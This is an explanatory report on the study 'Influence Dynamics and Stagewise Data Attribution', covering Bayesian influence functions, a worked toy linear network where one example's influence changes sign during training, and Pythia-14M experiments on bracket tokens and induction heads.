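# Does the influence of training data change sign as a neural network learns? The 2025 study "Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution"

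## What is training-data influence, and why might it change sign during training?

Training data attribution is the study of which training examples caused which behaviours of a trained model. The usual methods compute one score for each pair of examples, based on the finished network. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, argue that a single score can mislead, because one example's effect on another can grow, peak and reverse while the network learns. For example, dog pictures may help early in training, when the network is learning what a dog is, but later make it harder for the network to tell a poodle from a terrier.

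Jin Hwa Lee, Matthew Smith, Maxwell Adam and Jesse Hoogland first posted the paper in October 2025. Adam and Hoogland work at the research organisation Timaeus. The paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, and in June 2026 they revised it, adding experiments and weakening some claims. If the central claim holds, the order in which a network is trained on its data matters as well as the choice of data. In that case, an engineer who deletes examples because they look harmful at the end of training may be deleting ones that the network needed earlier.

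### Influence at the end of training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on an example. The influence of example i on example j is how much the loss on j would change if i counted slightly more in training. Leave-one-out retraining tests this directly by training the network again without i and comparing the losses on j. Doing this for each of millions of examples would take too much computation, so researchers estimate influence instead.

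The standard estimate, the classical influence function, comes from the robust statistics of the 1970s. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it into deep learning with *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). The derivation is short. Multiply the loss on each example by a factor βᵢ, which is ordinarily 1, and suppose that training has found the weights w₀ with the lowest total. At that minimum the gradients of all the examples (the directions in which their losses rise fastest) cancel out. Now raise βᵢ a little. The gradient of example i upsets the balance, and the weights have to shift until the gradients cancel again. How far they shift depends on how steeply the loss curves around the minimum, which is what the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, describes. The shift per unit of βᵢ is −H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ, where ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the loss on i. Multiplying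 by the gradient of the loss on j turns this shift in the weights into a change in the loss on j:

IF(i, j) = −∇ℓⱼ(w₀)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(w₀)

Suppose a toy network has one weight, the curvature is 4, the gradient for i is 2 and the gradient for j is 1. The influence is −1 × ¼ × 2 = −0.5, so raising βᵢ from 1 to 1.01 lowers the loss on j by about 0.005. If the two gradients pointed in opposite directions, the influence would be +0.5, and the same change would raise the loss. Negative influence is therefore helpful and positive influence harmful, a convention used from here on.

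The estimate works in simple models. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* tested it on a logistic regression that classified handwritten digits, and the predicted effect of removing a training point closely matched the effect of actually retraining without it. But logistic regression is an easy case, because with a little regularization its loss is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point that training reaches wherever it starts.

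### Where the classical formula breaks down

Neural networks usually have more weights than the data can pin down, so they have valleys of equally good settings rather than a single best one. Along the floor of a valley the curvature is zero, and a Hessian with zero curvature in any direction has no inverse, just as the number zero has none. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, name this as one of two conceptual problems with applying the formula to neural networks. The other is that engineers seldom train a network all the way to a minimum, and away from a minimum the formula has no obvious meaning.

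Away from a minimum, some curvatures may even be negative, which can reverse the sign of the influence. In the one-weight example, changing the curvature from 4 to −4 makes the influence +0.5, although the two gradients still agree. Applying the raw formula in the middle of training could therefore produce a reversal that comes from the inverse of the Hessian, not from the relation between the two examples.

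The common fix is damping, which adds a positive constant to every curvature so that, if the constant is large enough, none is zero or negative. This makes the formula computable, but it also changes what it measures, because damping penalizes moving far from the current weights. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the mismatch between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining into five parts. Three of them accounted for most of it: retraining from scratch can end in a different minimum from retraining that starts at the current weights, damping holds the weights near where they are, and a network that hasn't finished training would have kept changing anyway. The other two, from treating the response as linear and from solving the equations inexactly, were at least ten times smaller in most networks. They take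 this to mean that influence functions estimate fairly accurately how the network would respond if it stayed close to its present weights and predictions, rather than the result of leave-one-out retraining.

That question is good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples, but it is less suited to a network that is reorganising itself. Grosse and colleagues, who applied the method to language models with up to 52 billion weights, expected it to miss the formation of complex circuits and global rearrangements of a model's representation. The classical formula also depends only on the final weights, so it cannot account for when an example appeared in training. Juhan Bae, Wu Lin, Jonathan Lorraine and Roger Grosse point this out in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), and call the formula unsuitable for studying the removal of data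 at different stages of training.

### From a single network to a cloud of networks

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse Hessian. They replace the single setting of the weights with a probability distribution over settings, in which the probability of a setting w is proportional to exp(−total loss at w) times a prior. Settings that fit the data well get most of the probability. The influence of i on j is then the rate at which the average loss on j over this distribution changes as βᵢ rises.

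That rate has a simple form. Raising βᵢ moves probability away from settings where the loss on i is above its average and towards settings where it is below. If the loss on j also tends to be low in those settings, its average falls. Differentiating the average gives exactly minus the covariance of the two losses, and this is the Bayesian influence function, or BIF:

BIF(i, j) = −Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ)

The influence is helpful when the two losses tend to rise and fall together, which makes the covariance positive, and harmful when one tends to rise as the other falls. The definition doesn't require the weights to be at a minimum of the loss or the Hessian to be invertible, so it applies to any checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training).

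The BIF extends the classical formula. Kreer and colleagues show that where the loss is a bowl, the distribution approaches a Gaussian centred on the minimum, and the leading term of the BIF is the classical influence function. The next term involves products of Hessians and shrinks relative to the leading term as the amount of data grows. The two measures differ where a single bowl describes the loss landscape badly, as is normal for neural networks.

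It also fits a wider change in how researchers pose the attribution problem. Because training with a different random seed gives a different network, Bruno Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) to ask how removing examples shifts the whole distribution of trained models. Kreer and colleagues describe the BIF as one version of this approach, which measures the shift in the mean of the Bayesian distribution above.

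### Estimating the BIF at a checkpoint

Nobody can average over every setting of the weights of a large network, and for a study of training the global average would be beside the point, since what matters is the region where the network is now. Kreer and colleagues therefore replace the prior with a Gaussian centred on the checkpoint w₀. They draw samples from the resulting local distribution with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with noise added. The sampler starts at w₀ and repeats one update:

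new w = w − (ε/2) × [s × (average gradient on a random batch) + γ × (w − w₀)] + random noise of variance ε

The gradient term moves the weights towards lower loss, and the noise keeps them from settling. The γ term acts like a spring that pulls them back towards the checkpoint, w₀. A higher localization strength, γ, keeps the draws closer to w₀. The step size is ε, and s sets how strongly the distribution favours low loss.

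The researchers run several independent chains, and at each draw they record the network's loss on every example of interest. This gives a table with a row for each example and a column for each draw. The BIF of any two examples is the negative covariance of their rows, so one sampling run gives the influence of every example on every other. For a language model, each token (a word or piece of a word) can have its own row. Lee and colleagues use a variant of the sampler that adapts the step size for each weight, because it is less sensitive to how the step size is set.

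When influence is measured by raw covariance, an example whose loss swings widely will appear to have a large influence on everything. For their language models, Lee and colleagues therefore use the normalized BIF, which replaces the covariance with the correlation. This keeps the sign the same and limits the value to between −1 and 1.

The localization strength γ and s deserve more suspicion than the other settings because they are part of the definition of the distribution. Changing them changes the quantity being estimated, not just the accuracy of the estimate. Under the Gaussian approximation, γ plays the same role as the damping constant in the classical formula. Kreer and colleagues say that no rigorous account yet exists of how to choose these settings, and that the usual guarantees for the sampler may fail in neural networks. In practice, the estimates predict the results of retraining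 well in some experiments and less well in others.

The BIF is defined even for examples the network has not yet seen, which can hardly have influenced it so far. This matters early in training, when most of the data is still unseen. For an example already used, the BIF measures how the loss on j responds when βᵢ moves slightly away from 1. For an unseen example, βᵢ is 0, and the same derivative measures how the loss on j would respond if the example were added to the training data. The procedure is unchanged because the researchers can record losses on examples that are not used to compute the sampler's gradients.

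The BIF at step 5,000 describes how a distribution of networks around that checkpoint would shift if example i were given more weight and the distribution had time to settle again. It does not measure the effect that i had at step 5,000. Only an experiment can show whether the BIF matches what happens when an engineer shows the network more of i at that step.

### Why a Bayesian learner would change abruptly

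None of this yet gives a reason to expect reversals. Lee and colleagues take theirs from singular learning theory, the branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models whose minima are flat and not unique. Only one result matters here. Imagine an idealised learner that holds, at every moment, the full Bayesian distribution over weights given the n examples it has seen. Divide the possible weights into phases, regions that each correspond to one kind of solution. The probability of a phase depends on its free energy, which for large n is roughly

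n × (loss per example) + λ × log n

where λ measures the complexity of the solution. The phase with the lowest free energy holds most of the probability.

The penalty for poor fit grows in proportion to n, while the penalty for complexity grows only with its logarithm. A simple, rough solution can therefore dominate at first and a more complex, accurate one later. As an invented example, suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower per example than a simple one but a λ higher by 5. Ignoring the smaller terms in the formula, the two are equally probable at about 4,200 examples. The simple solution has about 81% of the probability at 4,000 examples and about 11% at 4,400. The learner spends a long time in one phase and then crosses quickly to the other, which is how the theory models a transition between stages of learning.

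### What a transition does to influence

Suppose that the distribution is split between an old phase, with probability p, and a new phase, with probability 1 − p. The law of total covariance, a standard identity in probability, divides the covariance of two losses into a part from within the phases and a part from the difference between them:

total covariance = average within-phase covariance + p(1 − p) × (change in mean loss i) × (change in mean loss j)

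The second part arises because knowing which phase a draw came from gives information about both losses. It is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest in magnitude when p is one half.

For example, suppose i is an ordinary picture of a poodle and j is a picture of a curly-haired terrier that is easily mistaken for one. In the old phase, the network recognises dogs but not breeds. In the new phase, it has begun to sort breeds by their coats, which helps it identify the poodle but misleads it about the terrier. Suppose the mean loss on i falls from 2.0 to 1.0, the mean loss on j rises from 1.0 to 1.6, and the covariance within each phase is +0.02. The product of the two changes is −1.0 × 0.6 = −0.6.

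| Probability of the old phase, p | Within-phase covariance | Between-phase part | Total covariance | BIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.02 | 0 | +0.02 | −0.02 (helpful) |
| 0.9 | +0.02 | −0.054 | −0.034 | +0.034 (harmful) |
| 0.5 | +0.02 | −0.15 | −0.13 | +0.13 (harmful) |
| 0.1 | +0.02 | −0.054 | −0.034 | +0.034 (harmful) |
| 0 | +0.02 | 0 | +0.02 | −0.02 (helpful) |

The influence changes sign once the new phase has about 3.5% of the probability, and by the midpoint its magnitude is more than six times what it was before the transition. If the loss on j had fallen by 0.6 instead, the between-phase part would have been positive and the BIF at the midpoint would have been −0.17, so the influence would still have spiked but would not have changed sign.

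In this example the reversal is temporary, and the poodle is helpful again once the transition is over. In the example of the dogs and the breeds, however, the influence turns harmful and stays harmful. For a reversal to last, the within-phase covariance itself has to differ between the old phase and the new one. This can happen because small changes in the weights may improve predictions for both pictures while the network only distinguishes dogs from other things, but once it separates breeds, a change that improves one prediction may worsen the other. The decomposition allows for lasting reversals but doesn't predict which pairs of examples will reverse, which depends on the structure of the data.

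The October 2025 version of "Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution" predicted a sharp peak in total influence at transitions, but the June 2026 version says only that a peak may occur under some conditions. The abstract in the conference proceedings still lists sharp peaks among the predictions. The weaker wording is correct because the identity above implies that influence has a turning point in the middle of a transition only if the product of the two loss changes is larger in magnitude than the difference between the two within-phase covariances. When a transition leaves either loss unchanged, that product is zero and there is no peak. In practice, a sampler held tightly to one checkpoint may also never cross into the other phase, in which case it measures only the within-phase part, however large the between-phase part is.

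### From the idealised learner to a real one

The argument so far applies to an idealized Bayesian learner, which can divide its probability between phases, with, for example, 90% in one and 10% in another. A real network has one setting of its weights at a time, and it follows a single path that depends on where it started and on the order of the data. The Bayesian learner also changes phase as the number of examples grows, while a real network can pass through a transition by taking more steps on the same data. Lee and colleagues call the link between Bayesian learning and the dynamics of stochastic gradient descent (the ordinary method of training) the main theoretical gap in their work.

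Earlier research gives some reason to think the theory may be useful despite this gap, since it has helped describe stagewise learning in small transformers trained in the ordinary way. Still, the total-covariance argument gives only a reason to look for reversals near transitions in real networks, and it cannot show that they happen. For a two-layer linear network that learns the features of a few animals and plants, Lee and colleagues could work out the effect of gradient training directly, without the Bayesian argument.

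## Does influence change sign in a small network that can be solved exactly?

The network comes from research on how people acquire concepts. Children usually learn broad categories before narrow ones, and long periods with little change can end in a sudden reorganisation. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, showed that a very simple neural network learns in the same way and derived a formula for its learning. Lee and colleagues chose this network because the formula gives the order of its stages in advance, so they could check whether influence reverses as the network moves between stages.

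### Eight living things and fifteen features

The training data are eight living things, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow, a penguin and a pine. The network has to produce a list of 15 features for each one. The features form a hierarchy: some belong to every living thing, some only to animals, some only to mammals, and some to a single item. The input is "one-hot", a list of eight numbers with a 1 in the item's own position and 0 everywhere else, so it doesn't indicate that a dog is more like a cat than like a pine. The network can learn this only from the features that the items share.

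The network has two layers of weights. W₁ connects the eight inputs to 50 hidden units, and W₂ connects the hidden units to the features. The network is linear, so its prediction for an input x is W₂W₁x. Lee and colleagues started it from tiny random weights and trained it on squared error for 10,000 epochs (passes through the data), using all eight items at every step.

A single layer could represent the same predictions, but with one-hot inputs each item would have its own weights, so training on the dog would not change the prediction for the cat. In the two-layer network, every item passes through W₂, so a change to W₂ that improves the prediction for the dog also changes the prediction for the cat.

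### Why the network learns broad distinctions first

Saxe and colleagues describe the learning by using the singular value decomposition to split the relation between items and features into modes. Each mode pairs a contrast among the items with the features that go with it. The strongest mode covers what all the items have in common. The next separates animals from plants, weaker ones separate groups such as mammals and birds, and the weakest separate single items such as the dog and the cat. A mode's strength in the data, s, is larger when its pattern spans more items and features.

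The network's own strength in a mode, g, starts near zero and grows until it reaches s. At time t it is

g(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/g₀)

where g₀ is the starting strength and τ is a unit of time that depends on the learning rate. The curve is S-shaped, with a long flat start, a steep climb and a levelling off.

This shape arises because g grows at the rate 2g(s − g)/τ. The factor g appears because each layer's gradient contains the other layer's weights, so both layers learn slowly while the weights in both are small. During this early period g grows exponentially at a rate proportional to s, so a mode twice as strong takes about half as long to emerge. A single-layer network lacks the factor g, so it learns all the modes at about the same time, without stages.

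The formula assumes that the network's modes already point in the same directions as the modes in the data, which is not true of random weights. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) proved in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* that when the initial weights are small, the directions line up early, while the loss is still flat, and the strengths grow later, largest first. Their proof applies to networks that have fewer hidden units than inputs and begin from a special starting point. Lee and colleagues' network has 50 hidden units and 8 inputs, so the proof doesn't cover it, but it does make the assumption plausible.

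Linear networks also learn in the same order when each training step uses only some of the data. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) studied linear networks trained on random batches, as engineers normally train larger models. The noise from the batches mainly changed how long each transition took, and the networks still learned the strongest modes first.

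### A worked example of the reversal

A short calculation, which is not in the study by Lee and colleagues, shows why the sign has to change in a network of this kind. If the gradients for the dog and the cat point in similar directions, a training step that lowers the dog's loss lowers the cat's loss too. Influence is therefore roughly minus the product of the two gradients. For two different items with one-hot inputs, the gradients in W₁ do not overlap, and what remains is

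gradient product = (eᵢ · eⱼ) × (hᵢ · hⱼ)

Here e is the remaining error on an item (its correct features minus the predicted ones) and h is the item's representation in the hidden units. If all the modes start from the same small strength, the second factor stays positive throughout training, because the broad modes that items share stay stronger than the narrow ones that separate them. The sign therefore depends on whether the remaining errors on the two items point the same way.

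Suppose the hierarchy has 15 features, one for each node of its tree: one for all living things, two for animals and plants, four for the groups below them and eight for the single items. The squared strengths of the modes are 15 for what all items share, 7 for animal against plant, 3 for mammal against bird and 1 for dog against cat. At the start the network predicts almost nothing, so the errors are the features themselves, and the similarity of two items' errors is the number of features the items share. The dog shares three with the cat, two with the sparrow and one with the pine.

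As the network learns each mode, that mode's contribution falls to zero. For the dog and the pine, the shared mode contributes 15/8 = 1.875 and the animal–plant mode contributes −7/8 = −0.875, for a total of 1. Once the network has learned the shared mode, only −0.875 is left. The table gives the similarity of the dog's error to the errors on the other three items.

| Latest mode learned | Dog and pine | Dog and sparrow | Dog and cat |
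|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| Shared by all living things | −0.875 | +0.125 | +1.125 |
| Animal against plant | 0 | −0.75 | +0.25 |
| Mammal against bird | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Dog against cat | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A positive number means that training on the dog is helpful, and a negative number means that it is harmful. The dog becomes harmful to the pine first, then to the sparrow and last to the cat. After the first stage, the network predicts the same average living thing for every input. The pine still has nearly the same hidden representation as the dog, so training on the dog wrongly raises the predictions of animal features for the pine too. The same happens later to the sparrow with mammal features and to the cat with features that only dogs have.

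The growth formula also gives the time of each sign change. If every mode starts at a strength of 0.0001, the dog becomes harmful to the pine at 1.28τ, to the sparrow at 1.56τ and to the cat at 2.41τ. The network is halfway through learning the animal–plant mode at 1.92τ, the mammal–bird mode at 2.82τ and the dog–cat mode at 4.61τ. So the dog becomes harmful to the cat while the network is still learning to tell mammals from birds, well before it can tell a dog from a cat.

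Saxe and colleagues had already found a similar reversal in the network's predictions. In a smaller data set with a canary and a salmon, the network's prediction that a salmon can fly at first gets stronger, because the network has learned that the salmon is an animal but not yet that it is a fish. Further training corrects the mistake. They proved that a single-layer network never makes this kind of temporary mistake.

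### What Lee and colleagues measured

Lee and colleagues tracked the dog's influence on the other items during training in three ways. They estimated the BIF at successive checkpoints, derived the influence from the growth formula, and retrained the network without the dog. To compare the two training runs, they subtracted the loss without the dog from the loss with it at each moment, so a positive difference means the dog was harmful at that point.

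All three gave similar curves. The dog's influence on the sparrow was helpful while the network was learning to tell animals from plants, and harmful once the network was learning to tell mammals from birds. Its influence on the pine was harmful during the animal–plant stage. The dog influenced the cat and the penguin in much the same way early on, but differently later. These changes came in the order shown in the table, although the curves also contain peaks that the table doesn't show.

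The derivation helps to explain the peaks. Giving the dog slightly more weight helps by strengthening every mode that the dog belongs to, so the network learns those modes a little sooner. In the middle of a steep climb, a small change in timing makes a large difference to the loss. For a mode with s = 1 and a starting strength of 0.0001, g is about 2.6 times as sensitive to a small change in s halfway up the climb as it is at the end. The extra weight also has a harmful effect, because it tilts the broad modes towards the dog's own features. Until the network has learned the mode that separates the dog from the cat, this tilt makes it predict that the cat has features that only the dog has. The harmful effect disappears once the network has learned both items.

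The derivation is less exact than the growth formula it relies on. It treats the change in weight as small, and Lee and colleagues used a 10% reduction to approximate removing the dog completely. It also changes the correlation between inputs and features while leaving the correlation among the inputs unchanged, which amounts to rescaling the dog's features rather than its weight in the loss. The retraining results involve no such approximation, so they are the most reliable of the three.

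Lee and colleagues then compared the timing of the peaks with the network's hidden representations, drawing each item's representation as a path on a two-dimensional map. The eight paths start together and branch first into animals and plants, then into smaller groups and finally into single items. The three largest harmful influences of the dog came at about the points where its path separated from the others. One would expect this if influence depends on which distinction the network is learning, though the comparison rests on matching three peaks to three branching points by eye.

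### How much the agreement is worth

The BIF depends on the sampler's settings, which Lee and colleagues chose in two steps. They first narrowed the range by checking which settings recovered the complexity measure λ, whose true value is known for linear networks. They then tried many combinations and displayed the one whose curve correlated best with leave-one-out retraining. Some of the agreement between the BIF and retraining therefore comes from this selection. The correlation changed smoothly from one setting to the next, so the match is not an accident of a single combination. But someone studying a large model, with no retraining results to tune against, should expect a worse match than the one displayed.

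This problem doesn't affect the evidence for the reversal itself, because neither the retraining nor the derivation uses the sampler.

The reversal also does not depend on a Bayesian measure. Lee and colleagues computed the damped classical influence function at each checkpoint and found the same trend. They tried damping constants from 0.001 to 10 times the largest curvature in absolute value. With weak damping, negative curvatures can remain and produce a false reversal, as in the one-weight example earlier. But they also used a version that replaces the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation that has no negative curvatures when the loss is squared error. The worked example above uses no curvature at all, and the sign still changes. Measuring influence only at the end of training hides the reversal, but in this network researchers can see it with either measure by applying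 it at several checkpoints.

### Removing the dog for 100 epochs

Ordinary leave-one-out retraining removes the dog from the start, so a difference in loss at epoch 6,000 may come from something that happened at epoch 1,000. To find out when the dog matters, Lee and colleagues removed it for only 100 epochs at a time, then put it back. They repeated this with starting points 200 epochs apart and, for each run, added up the difference in loss over the 100 epochs without the dog.

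"Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution" predicted from the influence curves that removing the dog would affect the cat most where the curve was lowest and where it was highest. As predicted, removing the dog hurt performance on the cat most near epoch 3,000 and helped it most near epoch 6,000. The critical period for the sparrow came earlier, as expected if the network separates mammals from birds before it separates dogs from cats.

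This is the most direct evidence in the experiment that the same example can help at one time and harm at another. The removal itself is an intervention that changes only the timing and doesn't depend on the sampler. The result is also close to what an engineer would want to know before changing the data partway through training.

The 100-epoch test measures only the immediate effect. Lee and colleagues stopped measuring when they put the dog back into the training data, and a network with 50 hidden units has enough capacity to learn all eight items afterwards. Lasting effects are possible in networks of this type, though. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) describes cases in which a temporary deficit early in training permanently changes what a linear network learns, depending on its depth and the structure of the data. The 100-epoch test was not designed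 to show whether briefly removing an example when its influence is strong can do the same. The dog is also one-eighth of the training data. In a large data set, many other examples would teach the network nearly the same thing, so removing one would matter far less.

### Is this a test of the two-phase argument?

Lee and colleagues present the experiment as confirming the predictions they drew from the Bayesian theory. It does confirm that influence changes sign and that the changes follow the stages of learning, but it is much weaker evidence for the theory's explanation, that this happens because probability moves from one phase to another.

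One reason is that the sampler settings that agreed best with retraining generally had a high localization strength, γ, which holds the sampler close to the checkpoint. γ acts as a damping constant, so the Hessian hardly matters when γ is much larger than the curvatures. By the approximation of Kreer and colleagues, the BIF is then close to minus the gradient product divided by γ. That is the quantity in the worked example, and it describes a single setting of the weights. A sampler held this close to the checkpoint is unlikely to visit two phases, so the between-phase part of the covariance probably contributes little to these curves.

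The stages also differ from the phases in the theory. Between transitions, the network stays near a saddle, a point where the loss is almost flat but still falls in some direction. According to *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021), these saddles explain the plateaus in the loss, and the network moves from one to the next as it adds modes. In the free-energy formula, each phase contains a local minimum instead. The Bayesian learner moves between phases only as it receives more examples, whereas this network trains on eight examples throughout.

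*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) raises the possibility that singular learning theory could provide a theoretical basis for the saddle-to-saddle picture. But Corlouer and colleagues caution that training on random batches approximates Bayesian inference only under conditions that neural networks violate, and that, unlike a Bayesian learner, it can get stuck along flat directions of the loss.

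The peaks can't show whether there are two phases either, because both explanations predict a peak in the middle of a transition. In the two-phase argument, the extra covariance is proportional to p(1 − p). In the growth formula, the effect of a small change in timing is roughly proportional to (g/s)(1 − g/s), which has the same form and is largest when the network has learned half of a mode. But the growth formula describes one network following one path, with no second phase for it to move to.

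## Does influence change sign in language models, and does the timing of data matter there?

Lee and colleagues could confirm the sign changes in the linear network by training it again without the dog. Nobody can do that for every word in a language model's training data, so they looked for reversals with the BIF alone, using checkpoints of a published model. In one later experiment, they changed the training of a small language model at different times.

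### Measuring influence between kinds of token

The published model is Pythia-14M, the smallest of the Pythia language models, with 14 million weights. Its developers released checkpoints from throughout its training so that other researchers could study how it changed. Lee and colleagues ran the sampler in 4 chains of 200 draws at each checkpoint they examined. They recorded the loss on every token in 600 sequences of 55 tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text.

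The 33,000 tokens form more than 500 million pairs, too many to follow one by one. The study sorted the tokens into classes by their role in the text, then averaged the normalized BIF (the negative of the correlation between two tokens' losses) over all the pairs between one class and another.

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Word part | "wa" or "vel" in "wavelength" |
| Word end | "ength" in "wavelength" |
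| Formatting | a line break, or a row of # signs |
| Left delimiter | an opening bracket |
| Right delimiter | a closing bracket |
| Induction pattern | the second "Geneva" in a text that mentions Lake Geneva twice |

A token can belong to several classes or to none.

If one rescales the losses so that every token's loss varies by the same amount, the average influence between two classes is minus the covariance of their mean losses. A helpful value between left and right delimiters therefore means that sampled networks that are better at predicting opening brackets also tend to be better at predicting closing ones. Only about one pair of tokens in 600 comes from the same sequence, so most pairs are brackets from unrelated texts. The measurement does not show whether seeing an opening bracket helps the network predict the closing bracket that follows it.

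Lee and colleagues checked whether influence reflects these classes by guessing each token's class from the 30 tokens with the strongest helpful influence on it, correcting for how common each class is. The guesses generally improved during training and were better than chance for every class by the end. The researchers also used this test to choose which sampler settings to display, so the classes may look somewhat more distinct than they would otherwise. But they found similar trends over time with all the settings they tried, and the test doesn't favour settings that produce a reversal.

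### Left and right delimiters

The clearest sign change is between left and right delimiters. Very early in training, learning from one type improves the network's predictions of the other. It soon starts to make those predictions worse, and this effect grows as the network learns to tell the two types apart.

A likely reason is that the network first learns how common each token is. At that stage, making all brackets more probable lowers the loss on both opening and closing ones. Later, it must learn which kind fits the context, and making an opening bracket more probable leaves less probability for a closing one. The dog's influence on the cat changed in the same way in the linear network. For the brackets, this explanation fits the curve but is still a guess, because no formula gives the order in which Pythia learns things.

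This result has opposite signs in the two versions of the paper, but the curves mean the same thing. In the October 2025 version, Lee and colleagues describe the influence between the two classes as high at first and then increasingly negative. In the June 2026 version, they describe it as negative at first and then positive. The earlier description treats a high value as a sign that two losses move together, while the later one includes the minus sign in the definition of the BIF, as this report does.

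The revision also divides the brackets into eight groups, the left and right versions of parentheses, square brackets, curly brackets and angle brackets. Influence between these groups differs in size and sign, and it changes during training. As training goes on, the left and right versions of square, curly and angle brackets come to help each other, which is the opposite of the trend for delimiters as a whole. This doesn't happen with parentheses. Lee and colleagues suggest that the left and right versions come to help each other because brackets come in pairs.

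The two results are compatible because the average over all delimiters includes many pairs of different types, such as an opening square bracket and a closing parenthesis. For example, if a quarter of the left–right pairs were of the same type and had an influence of −0.10, and the rest had an influence of +0.06, the average would be +0.02. The classes would then interfere overall even though matching brackets help each other. The reversal therefore applies to the average and may not hold for a particular pair of brackets.

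Left delimiters also came to share helpful influence with word parts, and right delimiters with word ends, which fits their positions in a text. The opposite pairings did not develop this influence. The link between left delimiters and word parts grew sharply late in training. These changes in strength show that influence varies over time, but not that it reverses.

### When does the network learn to copy?

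Induction is the most closely studied transition in small language models. When a text mentions Lake Geneva for the second time, a network can predict "Geneva" by finding the earlier "Lake" and copying the word that came after it. The attention heads that learn to do this are called induction heads. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one.

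In Pythia-14M, the helpful influence of induction tokens on one another strengthened until about step 30,000 and then weakened. Lee and colleagues describe this as a peak, not a sign change. They put the start of the rise at about step 1,000 in the 2025 version and at step 128 in the 2026 version. In both, they say the timing agrees with Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, but the two dates cannot fit the 2024 results equally well.

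Tigges and colleagues tracked several kinds of attention head through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. At each checkpoint, they identified the components a model used for two tasks, then measured how strongly the heads among them behaved like induction heads. In most of the models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens of training, which is about step 1,000 because Pythia models train on 2.1 million tokens at each step. By step 128, the models had trained on only about 270 million tokens.

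The earlier date therefore fits much better, although the comparison is rough. The public checkpoints jump from step 512 to step 1,000, so they can't show when a change happened within that gap, and Tigges and colleagues did not study the 14-million-weight model. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, retrained small Pythia models, including that one, and treated steps 1,400 to 1,500, also far later than step 128, as the period when induction heads emerge.

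Tigges and colleagues don't report that induction peaks at step 30,000 either. The declines they discuss are in other heads. Successor heads, which predict the next item in a series such as the days of the week, weaken later in training. In the 160-million-weight model, a head that copies names stopped doing so at about 30 billion tokens, or roughly step 14,000. Their work supports the idea that a component can form and later fade, but it doesn't independently confirm the peak in influence.

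An influence signal could still appear at step 128, because the induction class contains all repeated pairs of tokens, regardless of how the network predicts them. Many of these pairs, such as "of the", are common in ordinary text, and a network can learn them from their frequency without copying. Early changes in influence within this class may therefore reflect word frequencies, and induction heads may contribute only later.

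### A closer look at the transition

Because the public checkpoints were too far apart to show the transition in detail, Lee and colleagues trained another Pythia-14M from scratch on the same data in a different order, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps.

"Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution" also replaced ordinary text with artificial sequences for the measurement. The first half of each sequence was a string of random tokens and the second half repeated it, so the network could predict the second half only by copying. No two sequences shared any tokens, so any influence between their second halves could not come from particular words or common word pairs. The sampler's gradients still came from the Pile, so the artificial text didn't affect which networks the sampler visited.

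Influence between the repeated halves of different sequences jumped, peaked and then levelled off. The plot shows correlation, so the upward jump means that the influence became more helpful. Influence between the random first halves, or between a first half and a repeated half, did not jump. This is good evidence that the BIF responds to the network's ability to copy, and it is more convincing than the result for ordinary text because the artificial sequences leave few other explanations.

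Lee and colleagues also tracked the induction score, a standard measure of how strongly an attention head copies in this way. In the heads that became induction heads, the score began to rise just before the influence did, so an engineer who can already measure induction scores would not have detected the transition any sooner with the BIF. The BIF could be more useful for abilities that have no such score, since it requires only examples of the behaviour.

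In the two-phase argument, the between-phase part of the covariance is temporary, so influence that levels off and stays strong after the transition must come from within the new phase. There, a small change in the weights can make the network better or worse at copying in every sequence at once. The run ended at step 20,000, too early to show whether influence falls after step 30,000, as it did in the public model.

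### Giving induction data more weight at different times

All of this evidence comes from observing a network during ordinary training. Chen and colleagues criticized earlier work on data and induction heads, including that of Lee and colleagues, as "primarily observational". The June 2026 revision of "Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution" adds an experiment that changes the training.

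Lee and colleagues trained a language model with 3 million weights for 15,000 steps on text from the Pile. In each run, they multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four, but only during one 500-step window. They compared these runs with a baseline trained without this change. Every run started from the same weights and used the data in the same order.

"Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution" predicted the effect of extra weight from the BIF among induction tokens in the baseline. When the BIF is strongly negative, improving the prediction of one repeat should improve the prediction of others, so extra weight should help induction heads form. When the BIF is higher, the tokens help one another less or interfere, so extra weight should help less or even do harm. In the baseline, the BIF fell slowly for about 2,000 steps and then more quickly. Induction heads formed at about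 step 7,000, and the induction score peaked at about step 9,000.

| Window with extra weight | BIF in the baseline | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0–500 and 1,000–1,500 | Higher, falling slowly | Formed late or not at all |
| 2,000–2,500 | Beginning to fall quickly | Formed at about the usual time, but the score stayed high for longer |
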